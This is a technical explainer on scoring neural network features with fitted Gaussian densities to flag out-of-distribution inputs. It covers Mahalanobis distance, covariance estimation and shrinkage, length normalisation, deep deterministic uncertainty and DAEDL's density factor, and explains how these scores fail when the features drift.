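# Gaussian density scores on neural network features for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and how they fail when the features change

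## What a Gaussian density score is and what it means for features to drift

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list and reports its confidence, which can be close to 100% even for an input unlike anything in the training data. A Gaussian density score is a separate number that measures how common the input's internal representation was among the training examples. To build it, an engineer runs the training data through the trained network, collects the representations and fits a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve, in as many dimensions as the representation has) to each class. A low density is a reason to trust the prediction less. The score needs one pass through the network and no retraining. However, the Gaussians are fitted to representations from one particular set of weights, and if the weights change, the network no longer produces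 those representations.

### Features, and confidence far from the data

The representation is usually the vector of activations that the network computes just before its final classification layer, and its entries are the input's features. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used a 34-layer image network with 512 features. For each class, the final layer computes a weighted sum of the features, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. The largest output is the softmax confidence.

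If a network has only two features, every image is a point on a plane. Suppose cats form a cloud on the left, dogs form a cloud on the right, and a straight boundary runs between them. Softmax confidence depends only on which side of the boundary a point is on and how far it is from the boundary. A point far to the right of every dog in the training data therefore gets a higher confidence than the dogs do. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2024) shows a similar pattern for a network trained on two interlocking crescents of points. Uncertainty was high in a band along the boundary and low almost everywhere else, including on a separate cluster of points that belonged to neither crescent.

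Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this is a general property of networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant inside each. When almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays inside one region. The gaps between the logits then grow in proportion to the distance, and the softmax confidence of one class tends to 1. The theorem assumes only that no two classes have identical weights within a region. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration that divides all the logits by a constant, does not help because the gaps still grow without limit after the division.

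Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, where the behaviour is more erratic. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) looked at softmax entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes. For the same unfamiliar input, the entropy could be low, high or anything in between across several networks trained on the same data.

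### A Gaussian in one dimension

An example with invented numbers shows what a density adds. Suppose the network has a single feature, z, and the training set is half cats and half dogs. For the cats, z has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For the dogs, it has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The Mahalanobis distance from a class is the distance from its mean, measured in that class's standard deviations. An image at z = 3 is closer to the cat mean in raw distance (3 units versus 7), but closer to the dog mean in Mahalanobis distance (about 2.3 versus 3).

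The natural logarithm of a class Gaussian's density is −d²/2 − ln σ − 0.92, where d is this Mahalanobis distance and σ is the standard deviation. The density surrogate is the sum of the class densities, each weighted by its class's share of the training set. It is a simple fitted density used in place of the unknown density of the features. For comparison, suppose the softmax layer's dog logit exceeds its cat logit by 2(z − 3), so the boundary between the two classes is at z = 3.

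| Feature value z | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance to the nearer class | Log density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (typical cat) | 99.8% | 0 | −1.6 |
| 3 (on the boundary) | 50% | 2.3 | −5.0 |
| 10 (typical dog) | over 99.99% | 0 | −2.7 |
| 40 (unlike either) | over 99.99% | 10 | −52.7 |

Softmax confidence does not distinguish the typical dog from the image at 40, but their log densities differ by 50. With hundreds of features, the arithmetic is the same except that a covariance matrix replaces the standard deviation. Fitting one Gaussian per class to labelled features is called Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA).

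The image at z = 3 is a near-boundary input, one whose features lie between classes. Its density is lower than that of a typical cat or dog, but the image is not unfamiliar, since about one dog in fifty lies at least that far from the dog mean. Density is a poor measure of uncertainty about which class an input belongs to. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this by adding ambiguous digits to a set of handwritten ones and using pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. Softmax entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones but took arbitrary values on the clothing. Feature density separated the clothing from the digits, at least in a network trained to roughly preserve distances between inputs, but it mixed up clear and ambiguous digits. They therefore used both measures.

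### Unfamiliar inputs, and how to grade a detector

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Benchmarks for image classifiers usually separate the two by class, so a picture of an apple is OOD for a network trained only on animals and vehicles. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark covering about 40 detection methods, also splits OOD inputs by difficulty. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they include CIFAR-100, which has photographs of other things in the same style. Far-OOD inputs are plainly different, such as the house numbers from Google Street View in SVHN. The split is less principled for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues could not sort its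 OOD images by meaning, so they sorted them by how well existing detectors performed, and "near" on ImageNet therefore means little more than hard to detect.

A detector gives each input a score and flags those above some threshold. AUROC evaluates the scores without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability, in percent, that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ID input. Random guessing gives 50. If two OOD images score 0.9 and 0.4 and three ID images score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the OOD image has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 83.

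Computing AUPR requires choosing one group as "positive". Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are positive, recall is the share of positives that the detector flags, and AUPR is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on group sizes and on which group counts as positive. When Lee and colleagues used plain softmax confidence to tell CIFAR-10 from SVHN, AUPR was 85.40 with CIFAR-10 as positive and 93.96 with SVHN as positive. The detector was the same in both cases, but SVHN has 26,032 test images and CIFAR-10 has 10,000, so random scores would give an AUPR of about 72 with SVHN as positive and about 28 with CIFAR-10 as positive.

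Yoon and Kim count ID inputs as positive when computing AUPR. Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò (2026) state in *GEM-FI* that they count OOD inputs as positive, yet for Yoon and Kim's method on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, they report the same AUPR of 85.54 that Yoon and Kim published under the opposite convention. Unless they misstated their convention, the AUPR figures in their table are not all on the same scale.

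### Certainty about the probabilities themselves

A softmax output is a single list of class probabilities. Evidential networks, which include Yoon and Kim's method, instead output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over such lists. It has one positive parameter per class. Each parameter divided by the total gives the average probability of its class, and the total controls how tightly the distribution clusters around that average. With two classes, the parameters (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give an average of 50% each. Under (1, 1), every split of the probability between the two classes is equally likely, while under (50, 50), the probability of either class stays close to one half, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The first case is like a coin nobody has tossed, and the second is like a coin that has come up heads in 50 of 100 tosses.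 An unfamiliar image should produce something like (1, 1), and a familiar but ambiguous one something like (50, 50). A softmax output of 50–50 does not distinguish between the two cases. Here, "evidence" means the total of the parameters. Yoon and Kim call this total the precision, and in the original evidential scheme "evidence" means each parameter minus one.

### From a detector to a scale for confidence

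Lee and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mainly to detect unfamiliar inputs, though they also used it to classify inputs. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, it achieved an AUROC of 93.92, compared with 89.88 for softmax confidence. Adding a small perturbation to each input and combining scores from several layers raised this to 99.14. They tuned these additions on 1,000 images from each dataset, which requires having some of the unfamiliar data in advance. Zhang and colleagues later retested the method using tuning images whose classes did not overlap with the OOD test classes. The distance score did worse than softmax confidence in all eight of their main comparisons, and the version that combines layers did worse still. The distance score's shortfall was narrow on CIFAR-10 (84.20 against 88.03 for near-OOD) and large on the full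 ImageNet (55.44 against 76.02).

A Gaussian fitted to the features of an arbitrary network is therefore unreliable, and Mukhoti and colleagues suspected that the features were the cause. A network can map unfamiliar inputs onto the same features as familiar ones, a failure known as feature collapse, and no density fitted afterwards can tell them apart. They trained networks with spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch its input, before fitting the Gaussians. They also reinterpreted the density as a measure of the network's uncertainty due to lack of data, and used softmax for uncertainty between known classes. AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 97.86, about the same as an ensemble of five networks (97.73) and higher than the softmax entropy of an ordinary network (94.44). Against the near-OOD CIFAR-100, the gain over softmax was smaller (91.34 versus 89.39). *probly*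 (2026), a paper on a software library for uncertainty estimation, still describes the approach among current methods.

Yoon and Kim also use the density to change the prediction. They rescale the log density to a density factor s(x) between 0 and 1 and multiply the logits by it, so that an input in an empty region of feature space gets nearly equal class probabilities. This makes an error in the density more harmful, because it changes the confidence that users see.

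Mohammed and colleagues call a density fitted in advance "brittle to representation shift" and argue that it can systematically misrank near-boundary and near-OOD inputs when features drift. Their alternative centres on a learned gate, a small network that scales the classifier's predictions and is trained together with it.

### Three changes that are easy to confuse

"Shift" is an overloaded word in this literature, and whether the objection applies depends on what has changed.

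Sometimes only the inputs change, as when a classifier trained on daytime pictures is used at night with the same weights. A stored daytime picture still gets the features it had when the Gaussians were fitted, so the Gaussians describe the training features as well as before. The night pictures, however, get unusual features. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses night-time deployment as its example of covariate shift, in which familiar classes change their appearance, and contrasts it with semantic shift, in which new classes appear.

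Researchers disagree on whether a detector should react to covariate shift. *COOkeD* (2025) treats such inputs as ID because the classifier should handle them, and Zhang and colleagues likewise count a blurry image of a dog as a dog. Yoon and Kim instead test how well their method detects corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and its AUPR rises from 57.89 at the mildest level of corruption to 77.74 at the most severe. Tests on shifted inputs leave the network's weights unchanged, so a good result is no evidence that a density score still works after the network changes.

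Feature drift is a change in the features a network computes for the same input, and it happens only when the network's weights change. Suppose engineers fine-tune the cat and dog network after fitting the Gaussians, and every image's feature goes up by 5 while the softmax boundary moves from 3 to 8. All predictions and softmax confidences stay the same, so no accuracy test would reveal the change. But the stored Gaussians still have means of 0 and 10, so they no longer match the features. A typical cat, now at z = 5, lies 5 standard deviations from the stored cat mean and 1.7 from the stored dog mean. Adding classes to a classifier need not cause drift. Lee and colleagues do it by computing a mean for each new class and updating the shared covariance, without changing the network's weights.

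A fit can also be out of date when the network is first deployed. If engineers estimate the Gaussians after 80 of 100 passes through the training data and then finish training, the Gaussians describe the features of an earlier network than the one deployed. Fitting them at the end of training fixes this. If the network keeps changing after deployment, engineers need to re-estimate the Gaussians on current features, or use some substitute for refitting, each time the features drift.

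Published accounts of Yoon and Kim's method differ on when the Gaussians are fit. Mohammed and colleagues describe the density term as computed once and then kept fixed during training, which would make it an early fit. Yoon and Kim's own algorithms train the network to completion, then fit the Gaussians on its features and change no weights afterwards.

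## Fitting class Gaussians to a network's features

After training, fitting the Gaussians takes one pass through the training images. Each image's label determines which Gaussian its feature vector belongs to, so the estimates are plain averages. The two main difficulties are that a class may have too few images to estimate its spread accurately in hundreds of dimensions, and that the network may have discarded the information that would distinguish an unfamiliar input from familiar ones.

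### Class weights, means and covariances

The engineer first chooses a layer. Lee and colleagues compared the blocks of a DenseNet, an image network, and found that earlier blocks often separated unfamiliar images better than the final features did. They therefore scored every layer and took a weighted sum of the scores, with weights from a logistic regression on validation samples. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, note that the field has since moved to using only the final features, which need no such weights. A convolutional layer has one activation per channel at each position in the image, and engineers usually average each channel over all positions.

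The engineer then runs every training image through the frozen network, with dropout and random image distortions switched off, and stores its feature vector z. If Nₖ of the N images belong to class k, the estimates are:

- class weight: πₖ = Nₖ / N
- class mean: μₖ = the average of z over class k
- class covariance: Sₖ = the average of (z − μₖ)(z − μₖ)ᵀ over class k
- shared covariance: S = ∑ₖ πₖSₖ

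With m features, a covariance is an m × m matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries measure how pairs of features vary together. For a new input, the squared Mahalanobis distance from class k and the log density of that class are:

dₖ² = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Sₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

ln qₖ(z) = −½dₖ² − ½ ln det Sₖ − (m/2) ln 2π

The density surrogate is the weighted sum q(z) = ∑ₖ πₖqₖ(z). With one feature, the second formula reduces to the one in the cat and dog example.

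A covariance matrix has m perpendicular principal directions (its eigenvectors), and the variance along each is an eigenvalue. The squared distance is the sum of the squared deviations along these directions, each divided by the variance in that direction. A small deviation in a direction where the class hardly varies can therefore add more to the distance than a large one elsewhere. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so the middle term lowers the density of widely spread classes.

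### One shared covariance or one per class

Lee and colleagues used a shared covariance because of a link with softmax. With S in place of Sₖ, the squared distance expands to:

−½dₖ² = μₖᵀS⁻¹z − ½μₖᵀS⁻¹μₖ − ½zᵀS⁻¹z

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the class probabilities. The remaining terms form a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is the form of a softmax layer's logit. If the classes are Gaussians with a shared covariance, a softmax layer can therefore reproduce their class probabilities exactly. But the cancelled term keeps growing as z moves away from all the data. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) uses this to show that logits can give perfect class probabilities and still fail to track the density.

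A softmax layer can classify well on features of many shapes, so its accuracy does not show that the features are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues found that assigning each test image to the class at the smallest Mahalanobis distance matched softmax accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This is good evidence that the class means are far apart relative to the spread of the classes, but weak evidence about the tails of the distribution, where unfamiliar inputs tend to fall.

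Mukhoti and colleagues instead gave each class its own covariance. On their wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, switching to a shared covariance lowered AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 91.34 to 82.90 but raised it slightly against SVHN, from 97.86 to 98.41. Separate covariances have so far worked mainly on small datasets with adapted training. Müller and Hein write that attempts to add them to existing ImageNet networks have not succeeded.

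### Too few images for the covariance

A covariance matrix is symmetric, so with 512 features it has 512 × 513 / 2 = 131,328 free entries, but CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. Once the class mean is subtracted, the 500 feature vectors span at most 499 directions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 13 of the 512. The matrix is singular (it has no inverse). Every new image of the class will deviate at least slightly in those directions, so dividing by the estimated variance would put it infinitely far from the class mean.

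The non-zero estimates are also poor. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction. Random matrix theory gives the approximate range of the estimated eigenvalues:

| Images in the estimate | Example | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | one CIFAR-100 class | 0 | 4.05 |
| 5,000 | one CIFAR-10 class | 0.46 | 1.74 |
| 50,000 | all classes, shared covariance | 0.81 | 1.21 |

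The main practical argument for sharing one covariance matrix across classes is that separate matrices are large and hard to estimate. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 images per class, and a common residual network produces 2,048 features. Separate matrices would need about 2.1 billion distinct entries in total, and each would have an estimated variance of zero in around 750 directions.

Shrinkage, a standard repair, replaces the estimate S with (1 − λ)S + λvI, where v is the average eigenvalue, I is the identity matrix and λ lies between 0 and 1. The principal directions stay the same, but every eigenvalue moves towards the average. The table shows how much a deviation of one unit adds to the squared distance when v = 1. In the example above, the correct value is 1 in every row.

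| Estimated variance in that direction | No shrinkage | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 10 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.4 |

Even light shrinkage removes the worst errors. Heavy shrinkage works well in this example only because the true variances are equal. In real features the variances differ widely, and at λ = 1 the score becomes straight-line distance, which ignores those differences. A sensible way to choose λ is to maximise the average log density of familiar images held out from the fit, which requires no unfamiliar data. Engineers can also shrink each class covariance towards the shared one, which keeps some of each class's own shape.

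Lee and colleagues instead handled singular matrices with a pseudo-inverse. Zisselman and Tamar (2020) explain in *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection* that this restricts the calculation to the directions in which the training features vary. An input that is unusual only in another direction therefore gets no penalty. The pseudo-inverse also leaves tiny non-zero eigenvalues unchanged, so the value in the second row of the table would still be 1,000.

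### From distances to a score

Lee and colleagues scored an input by its distance to the nearest class. Morteza and Li proposed ln ∑ₖ exp(−½dₖ²), which adds the densities of all classes. They proved that if the features are a mixture of equally common Gaussians with a shared covariance, a threshold on this sum is equivalent to a threshold on the true density. Weighting each class's density by how common the class is extends the result to classes of unequal size.

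The proof made no practical difference in their experiments. Averaged over six OOD datasets, AUROC was 93.23 for the sum and 93.24 for the nearest class on CIFAR-10, and 82.67 and 82.70 on CIFAR-100. The logarithm of a sum of K terms exceeds the logarithm of its largest term by at most ln K, which is 4.6 for 100 classes, and by only 0.7 for an input midway between two classes and far from the rest. These gaps are small compared with ½dₖ², which averages about 256 for members of a Gaussian class in 512 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 16.

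When each class has its own covariance, an engineer should use the density, because the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance may not have the highest density. In the cat and dog example, an image at z = 2.6 is closer to the dogs in Mahalanobis distance (2.5 versus 2.6 for the cats), but its log density is higher under the cat Gaussian (−4.3 versus −5.1 for the dogs).

A threshold on density is the best possible test only if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly through feature space. Otherwise, the best test uses the ratio of the density of familiar inputs to the density of unfamiliar ones, and the second density is unknown. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) approximates this ratio with one extra Gaussian fitted to all the training features regardless of class. The relative Mahalanobis distance is dₖ² − d₀², where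 d₀ is the distance under the extra Gaussian. The score uses the smallest value across the classes.

They took the idea from earlier work on likelihood ratios between two generative models. To see why the plain distance fails, they split it into its principal directions for a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images had clearly larger distances than familiar ones in the 120 directions with the highest variance, and about the same distances in the rest. The remaining directions still add noise. For Gaussian features, each contributes 1 on average with a variance of 2, so 400 of them add a random amount with a standard deviation of 28. The class Gaussian and the overall Gaussian nearly coincide in these directions, so the subtraction removes most of their contribution. It raised AUROC from 74.98 to 81.08.

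On a benchmark of bacterial DNA sequences, the gain was larger, from 53.10 to 68.98. The plain score had reached 66.19 early in training, then fell as test accuracy rose from 82.20% to 85.71%. The plain score can therefore work less well on a more accurate network. The relative score improved along with accuracy and then levelled off.

The advantage largely disappears in networks pre-trained on a large dataset and then fine-tuned on the familiar classes. For a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) tested on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, relative distance scored much higher before fine-tuning (79.91 versus 67.19) and slightly lower after it (93.09 versus 94.42). Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative directions.

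### Feature length and the Gaussian assumption

Müller and Hein tested the assumptions directly. Their first model, SwinV2-B, is a transformer with 1,024 final features and 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet. They used NINCO, a set of OOD images that its makers had cleaned of ImageNet classes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the plain Mahalanobis score wrongly accepted 58.2% of the NINCO images, which is its false positive rate. The rate was only 31.3% for a less accurate vision transformer trained with a carefully chosen mix of augmentation and regularisation ("augreg").

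In high dimensions, vectors drawn from one Gaussian have nearly the same length. Müller and Hein proved a bound of this kind. They also drew samples from the fitted Gaussians and compared their lengths with those of the real features, which varied much more, both within and between classes. They then subtracted the class means and plotted the quantiles of the features against those of a normal distribution. Extreme values were far more common than in a normal distribution for SwinV2-B and DeiT3, another transformer, but roughly as common as expected for the augreg network.

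They also tested whether the classes share a covariance. They took the squared relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance, and averaged it over all directions. A perfect match would give 0. The result was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3 and 0.05 for the augreg network. The plain score worked best on the augreg network, which came closest to meeting its assumptions.

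Because of these violations, short feature vectors in SwinV2-B got small distances whether or not the input was familiar. Plain black or single-colour images produce weak activations and therefore short vectors, and the score failed 10 of 17 tests on such simple synthetic images. To fix this, Müller and Hein divide every feature vector by its length, both before the fit and at test time. With this normalisation, SwinV2-B failed none of the 17 tests, its covariance mismatch fell to 0.12, and its false positive rate on NINCO fell to 31.3%. Across 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets, the average false positive rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 of the networks improved. Two of the three exceptions were augreg networks, whose vector lengths had not been a problem. Relative distance improved less with normalisation (from 41.8% to 38.9%), so combining the two fixes was worse on average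 than normalisation alone.

In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) adjust the amount of normalisation by dividing each vector by its length raised to a power β, so that β = 0 leaves the features unchanged and β = 1 gives every vector the same length. The best β varied widely between networks and OOD datasets and was sometimes negative. To choose β without unfamiliar data, they multiply two measurements of the familiar features. One is local intrinsic dimension, which uses nearest-neighbour distances to estimate how many directions the features occupy locally. The other is the rate at which the within-class eigenvalues decline from largest to smallest. Across networks, a lower product was associated with better detection.

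For 12 transformers, the average false positive rate was 37.2% with no normalisation, 36.0% with β = 1 and 35.3% with the selected β. The selected β was only slightly better than β = 1 on average, and was worse on some networks. Janiak and colleagues studied the geometry of the features and did not test whether they are Gaussian. Their results do limit how far Ren and colleagues' diagnosis applies. When they recomputed the score from subsets of directions, one vision transformer did best using mainly the low-variance directions, which carried almost no signal in Ren and colleagues' network.

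### Using the distances to every class

All these scores depend entirely or almost entirely on one class. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026; not the Yoon and Kim of the evidential method) adds the variance of the squared distances across classes. A familiar image is usually close to one class mean and far from all the others. If it sits exactly on its own mean, and all C class means are a distance K apart, one squared distance is 0 and the others are K², so the variance is (C − 1)K⁴/C². An input equally far from every class has a variance of 0. The score is −minₖ dₖ² + α Varₖ(dₖ²), computed on length-normalised features.

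The equal spacing comes from neural collapse, a pattern in which long training pulls each class's features towards their mean and spreads the class means evenly. A network needs at least C − 1 features to space C class means evenly. The AUROC gain over normalisation alone was 1.19 points for a network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, and 0.30 points for one with 768 features.

Kim and Yoon tested the main variants under one protocol, so their AUROC figures are easier to compare than figures from separate papers. The ImageNet column is an average over three networks.

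| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.94 | 78.71 | 80.75 |
| Plain Mahalanobis distance | 88.12 | 66.85 | 80.24 |
| Length-normalised distance | 90.80 | 82.75 | 87.75 |
| Length-normalised distance plus variance | 91.12 | 83.80 | 88.64 |
| Distance to nearby training images | 91.81 | 78.35 | 83.36 |

Length normalisation produces most of the improvement. The variance term adds about a point or less, and choosing α required a validation set that included unfamiliar images. On its own, the variance had an AUROC of only 59.91 on ImageNet.

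### More flexible densities

If the features are not Gaussian, a normalising flow can fit a density of another shape. A flow is an invertible function f, usually a neural network, trained to turn the data into a standard Gaussian. The log density of a feature vector z is then the Gaussian log density of f(z) plus the logarithm of the factor by which f stretches volume at z. Zisselman and Tamar proved that when f is linear, the best-fitting flow is exactly the Gaussian with the sample mean and covariance. They started from that solution, added ten non-linear blocks that initially changed nothing, and trained only those blocks, so the model departed from the Gaussian fit only where doing so fitted the data better.

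For a residual network trained on CIFAR-100, the detector flagged 70.4% of scene photographs from the LSUN dataset, up from 38.4% with Lee and colleagues' method, at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. These detectors combine several layers, so the gain is evidence mostly about the network as a whole. Ren and colleagues tried a simple flow on the final features alone, again with CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and it raised AUROC from 74.91 to 76.10. Using flows for the relative score as well gave 78.34, below the Gaussian version's 81.01. On final features, what the density was compared with mattered more than its exact shape.

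### Feature collapse

Training rewards a network only for telling its own classes apart, so the network can map unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. No choice of density can make up for this feature collapse. A network that separates cats from dogs by ear shape can ignore everything else, so it may place a toy with pointed ears among the cats. Feature collapse differs from neural collapse, which concerns only the familiar classes.

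The remedy that Mukhoti and colleagues adopted aims to keep distances between features roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

K_L · (input distance) ≤ (feature distance) ≤ K_U · (input distance)

The lower bound prevents different inputs from merging, and the upper bound prevents small changes in the input from causing large jumps in the features. A map that satisfies both is called bi-Lipschitz. Residual connections help with the lower bound. A residual block outputs x + g(x), where x is its input and g is the function computed by its layers. If g stretches distances by a factor of at most L, with L below 1, the block changes any distance by a factor between 1 − L and 1 + L. Spectral normalisation controls L by estimating the most a layer's weight matrix can stretch any vector and scaling the weights down when this exceeds a chosen cap.

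The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With L = 0.5, ten blocks could shrink a distance a thousandfold or enlarge it 58-fold. A strict lower bound for all possible images is impossible, because no continuous function can map every 32 × 32 colour image (3,072 numbers) to 512 features without giving some different images the same features. *probly* therefore describes the map as only approximately bi-Lipschitz. Distance between pixels is also a crude measure of difference, because a slight shift changes most of a photograph's pixels but not what it shows.

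The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. Mukhoti and colleagues tested how well feature density separated clear and ambiguous digits from pictures of clothing. Its AUROC was 71.41 in LeNet, a small early network; 89.01 in VGG-16, a deeper network without residual connections; and 99.91 in a residual network with spectral normalisation. When the task was to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN, a wide residual network scored 96.08 without spectral normalisation and 97.86 with it, while VGG-16 scored 89.25 and 89.62. The architecture made more difference than the normalisation, although these networks differ in more than their residual connections.

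### Deep deterministic uncertainty

Mukhoti and colleagues call their full method deep deterministic uncertainty. It combines such a network, trained with the usual classification loss, with one Gaussian per class and the softmax entropy. At test time, the user checks the density first. If it is low, the user should not trust the prediction, whatever the entropy is. If it is high, the entropy shows whether the input is clear or ambiguous.

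The recipe keeps the softmax layer even though the Gaussians could also supply class probabilities. For a class y and features z, the joint log density splits into two parts:

ln q(y, z) = ln q(y | z) + ln q(z)

Good class probabilities require a high value of the first part on the training data, and a good density requires the same of the second. Gaussian discriminant analysis maximises the sum of the two, and Mukhoti and colleagues proved that the resulting model is not necessarily the best at either. Its class probabilities can be badly wrong. In the cat and dog example, the dogs have the wider Gaussian, so their density exceeds that of the cats everywhere below z = −5.3. The model would give an image at z = −20 a near-certain probability of being a dog, although the cats lie between it and the dogs.

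Softmax entropy is equally unsuited to measuring unfamiliarity. In an ensemble, the entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the members plus a term for their disagreement. Suppose two inputs have the same total, but the members disagree more on the less familiar one. Their average entropy must then be lower on that input, so at least one member is more certain about it than about the familiar one. An engineer who trains a single network cannot tell in advance whether it will behave like that member.

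The separation helped in a test of active learning, where an algorithm chooses which images people should label next. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and added five at a time. Choosing the digits with the lowest density reached 90% accuracy with 160 labels, while choosing those with the highest softmax entropy needed 245. They then used a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. The density method reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, but the entropy method never exceeded about 50%, because ambiguous digits have high entropy and labelling them adds little.

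Keeping the density and softmax entropy as separate scores doesn't settle how to combine them when a user needs a single measure of confidence. The default implementation in *probly* doesn't provide a total. When a user wants to withhold the least certain predictions, it uses softmax entropy alone to choose them and ignores the density.

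## Turning the fitted density into a confidence scale

A user cannot judge from a log density of −250 alone whether to trust a prediction, because the value depends on the number of features and their units and has no fixed range. Yoon and Kim's Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning (DAEDL) rescales the log density to a factor between 0 and 1 and multiplies the logits by it. A single output then reflects both the choice between classes and how familiar the input is.

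### From log density to Dirichlet parameters

In the original evidential networks, each Dirichlet parameter is 1 plus a non-negative number that the network computes for the class. Yoon and Kim argue that the added 1 can outweigh the network's output. With three classes and network outputs of (1, 0, 0), the parameters are (2, 1, 1), so the favoured class gets a probability of only 50%. They drop the 1 and use the exponential of the logit as the parameter. Dividing each parameter by the total then gives the softmax probabilities.

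Training minimises the expected squared error between the label and class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution, plus a penalty that pulls the parameters of the wrong classes towards 1. After training comes the Gaussian fit, with a separate covariance for each class. Predicting a new input x takes five steps:

1. Compute the features z and the logits.
2. Compute the log density ln q(z) under the weighted sum of class Gaussians.
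3. Subtract d_min, the lowest log density of any training image, and divide by d_max − d_min, where d_max is the highest.
4. Replace a negative result with 0 and a result above 1 with 1. This gives the density factor s(x).
5. Multiply every logit by s(x) and exponentiate.

In symbols:

s(x) = clip[(ln q(z) − d_min) / (d_max − d_min)]

αₖ(x) = exp(s(x) · logitₖ(x))

The class probabilities are the softmax of the logits after each logit is multiplied by s(x), so DAEDL is temperature scaling with a separate temperature, 1/s(x), for each input. Unlike a single fixed temperature, this can correct overconfidence far from the data. With clipping, s(x) reaches exactly 0 at a finite distance from the data, and all classes then get the same probability. The table shows the effect on an input with logits (4, 1, 0).

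| s(x) | Temperature | Dirichlet parameters | Total | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 54.6, 2.7, 1 | 58.3 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.4, 1.6, 1 | 10.0 | 0.74 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2.7, 1.3, 1 | 5.0 | 0.54 |
| 0 | infinite | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.33 |

The total evidence also falls, and at s(x) = 0 every list of class probabilities is equally likely. But the formula alone does not guarantee that evidence falls with density. Subtracting 4 from each logit gives (0, −3, −4), which has the same class probabilities at every value of s(x). Its total is 1.07 at s(x) = 1 and 3 at s(x) = 0, so the evidence would rise as the input became less familiar. The training penalty makes this unlikely because it pushes wrong-class parameters toward 1, which corresponds to a logit of 0. A well-trained network therefore gives familiar inputs one large positive logit and keeps the others near 0.

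### What sets the scale

Multiplying the logits by a positive s(x) preserves their order, so DAEDL can lower confidence in a wrong prediction but cannot change the predicted class. When s(x) is 0, all classes tie and the software must pick one arbitrarily.

Familiar test images should seldom get a confidence of 0. Yoon and Kim trained on 47,500 CIFAR-10 images. If test features had the same distribution as training features, a test image would have a 1 in 47,501 chance of falling below the training minimum. The real chance is probably higher, because the features of training images tend to lie closer to their class means than those of new images do.

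The scale depends on only two training images, the ones with the highest and lowest log densities. In the earlier cat and dog example, suppose these are a cat at z = 0 and a dog at z = 20. Adding one outlier at z = 40, labelled as a dog, to a training set of thousands of images barely changes the fitted Gaussians, but it lowers d_min from −8.3 to −52.7.

| Feature value z | Log density | s(x) | Confidence | s(x) with the freak image | Confidence with the freak image |
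|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (typical cat) | −1.6 | 1 | 99.8% | 1 | 99.8% |
| 3 (on the boundary) | −5.0 | 0.49 | 50% | 0.93 | 50% |
| 10 (typical dog) | −2.7 | 0.83 | over 99.99% | 0.98 | over 99.99% |
| 19 (unusual dog) | −7.2 | 0.16 | 99.4% | 0.89 | over 99.99% |
| 30 (unlike either) | −24.9 | 0 | 50% | 0.54 | over 99.99% |
| 40 (unlike either) | −52.7 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |

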